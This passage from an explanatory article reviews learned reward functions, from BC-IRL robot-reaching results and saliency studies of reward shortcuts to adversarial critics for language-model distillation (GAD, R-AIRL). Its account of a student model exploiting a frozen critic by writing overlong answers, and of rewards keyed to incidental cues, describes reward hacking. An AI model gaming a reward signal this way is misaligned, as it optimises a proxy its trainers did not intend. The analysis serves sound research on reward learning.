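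The paper's method, BC-IRL, evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. In each round, the policy takes one PPO step on the current reward. BC-IRL then measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's, works backwards through the PPO step to find how each reward-network weight contributed to that error, and adjusts the weights. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward has to give useful guidance in states the expert never visited. In the point task, the learned reward formed a smooth bowl around the goal, and new policies scored 0.04 from the new positions.

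A second experiment used 100 demonstrations of a simulated seven-joint robot arm reaching for goals inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides. The researchers then enlarged the cube. The table gives the success rates.

| What they transferred | 0.25 m | 0.4 m | 0.55 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| AIRL reward | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| AIRL policy | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GAIL policy | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
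| Cloned policy | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

AIRL's reward was clearly useful in moderately larger cubes, where a new policy trained on it did much better than the transferred policy, but retraining had no advantage in the largest cube. BC-IRL's reward generalized better, but the right reward in these tasks is roughly the distance to a goal, which a smooth network extrapolates easily. BC-IRL's objective doesn't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, and changing the start or goal doesn't test for this ambiguity the way changing the dynamics would.

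### Inspecting a learned reward

Retraining shows whether a reward works in a given environment but not why. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied what learned rewards depend on. They fitted networks directly to the true reward on an expert's transitions instead of learning the reward through imitation. This should be an easier problem, so adversarial critics may make errors similar to the ones they found.

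In one test, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in a small grid. A saliency map, which marks the inputs that most affect a network's output, showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the picture after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 1 when no goal block was visible, since the agent covers the block when it arrives. They checked this with artificial pictures. The network output about 1 when they removed the goal block, and about 0 when they added a second block, even though the agent had reached the first.

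Yet new policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a grid with two goals. In that grid, the network's output was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail if the grid contained an object that destroyed the goal blocks, because the agent would seek out that object. Inspecting a reward can thus reveal a failure that no available test environment would trigger, though some of the faults it finds may never matter.

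They found a similar shortcut in the video game Seaquest, where the learned reward responded mainly to the score on the screen. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) extends this kind of test from single altered inputs to whole trajectories.

### Critics for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied adversarial imitation to large language models. The expert is a stronger model or a human author, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds the next token, which is a word or part of one. Suppose the expert is soft-optimal with λ = 1 and there is no discounting. The formula for the rewards that explain an expert then adds up, over a complete answer y to a prompt x, to

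log p_E(y|x) + v(x),

where p_E(y|x) is the probability that the expert writes y. The demonstrations therefore determine the total reward of each answer up to a constant for the prompt, which is enough to rank answers. They don't determine how the total divides among the tokens, because shaping can move reward from one token to another.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small student models to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, from its answers to 200,000 prompts. Their method, GAD, trains a critic that gives each complete answer a score D. The critic learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's by minimising −log σ(D(teacher) − D(student)), and the student learns to raise the critic's score for its own answers. GPT-4o's grade for a student with 14 billion parameters rose from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 after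 ordinary supervised training on the teacher's answers and 51.7 for the teacher.

They also tried a frozen critic. They trained a student on the teacher's answers, froze it, and trained a critic to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. They then froze the critic and trained the student to maximise its score. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, very unlike the teacher's. When the critic kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

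Even an accurate critic can be exploited this way. The optimal critic under GAD's loss gives a response y to prompt x the score log(p_E(y|x)/q(y|x)) plus a constant for the prompt, where p_E and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities of writing y. Suppose the teacher gives a long answer 10% of the time and the student 1% of the time. The ratio is 10 for the long answer and 0.91 for the short one, so a student that maximises the frozen score will always give the long one. A critic that keeps learning starts to score long answers below short ones once the student gives them more than 10% of the time.

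Chi and colleagues did not test the critic that remains after adversarial training. That critic has seen more kinds of student answers, but its scores should also be flatter. Their result for the co-trained critic also needs a small qualification, because they chose checkpoints partly by whether the answers had an acceptable length.

Two papers from September 2026 try to improve GAD's reward. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* shows that the reward depends on which student answers the critic trains against, and stabilises it by keeping comparisons in use for longer. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* recalibrates the scores within each group of answers to a prompt. This matters because GRPO, the usual algorithm, divides the score differences within a group by their standard deviation. A critic that gives every answer nearly the same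 score can therefore cause updates as large as those of an informative critic, even if the remaining differences are noise.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went further in reusing a critic. Their method, R-AIRL, learns from worked solutions to mathematical, scientific and medical questions. A critic trained to separate expert text from the model's text might learn only style, so they changed the labels. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted. The critic can therefore still score solutions differently when the model writes like the expert.

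Training with the reward beat supervised training in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three versions each time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 85.8% correctly when the critic scored only the end of each solution, 38.4% when it scored every token, and 70.1% with supervised training. The critic and the model were trained together in the runs that used the reward.

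Fanconi and colleagues then used the learned critic to choose the best of 16 solutions to each question, which raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points over a single attempt. The critic also helped in most cases on other datasets and with other models. This is good evidence that a critic learned from demonstrations can rank answers after training, but ranking samples is a less demanding test than retraining. Choosing among 16 samples can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, whereas reinforcement learning can turn a very rare answer into the usual one, as happened with the frozen GAD critic.

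The critic also located the first faulty step in a solution with up to 86.1% accuracy. Demonstrations alone don't determine how reward is divided among tokens, so this ability probably comes largely from the inserted errors. Checking whether a final answer matches the expert's is also close to checking whether it is correct, at least in mathematics. R-AIRL's success is therefore only partly due to adversarial imitation.

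Other methods differ mainly in the data they require. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model to produce expert-like answers through reasoning, and trains a critic to distinguish them from the expert's. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) needs only reference answers, without worked solutions or a program that checks correctness. It contrasts this with AIRL-S (Jin and colleagues, 2025), which trains its critic on solutions already filtered for correctness and adds a separate reward for correct results. If a critic trained that way ranks answers well, the reason may be the correctness labels as much as the adversarial training.
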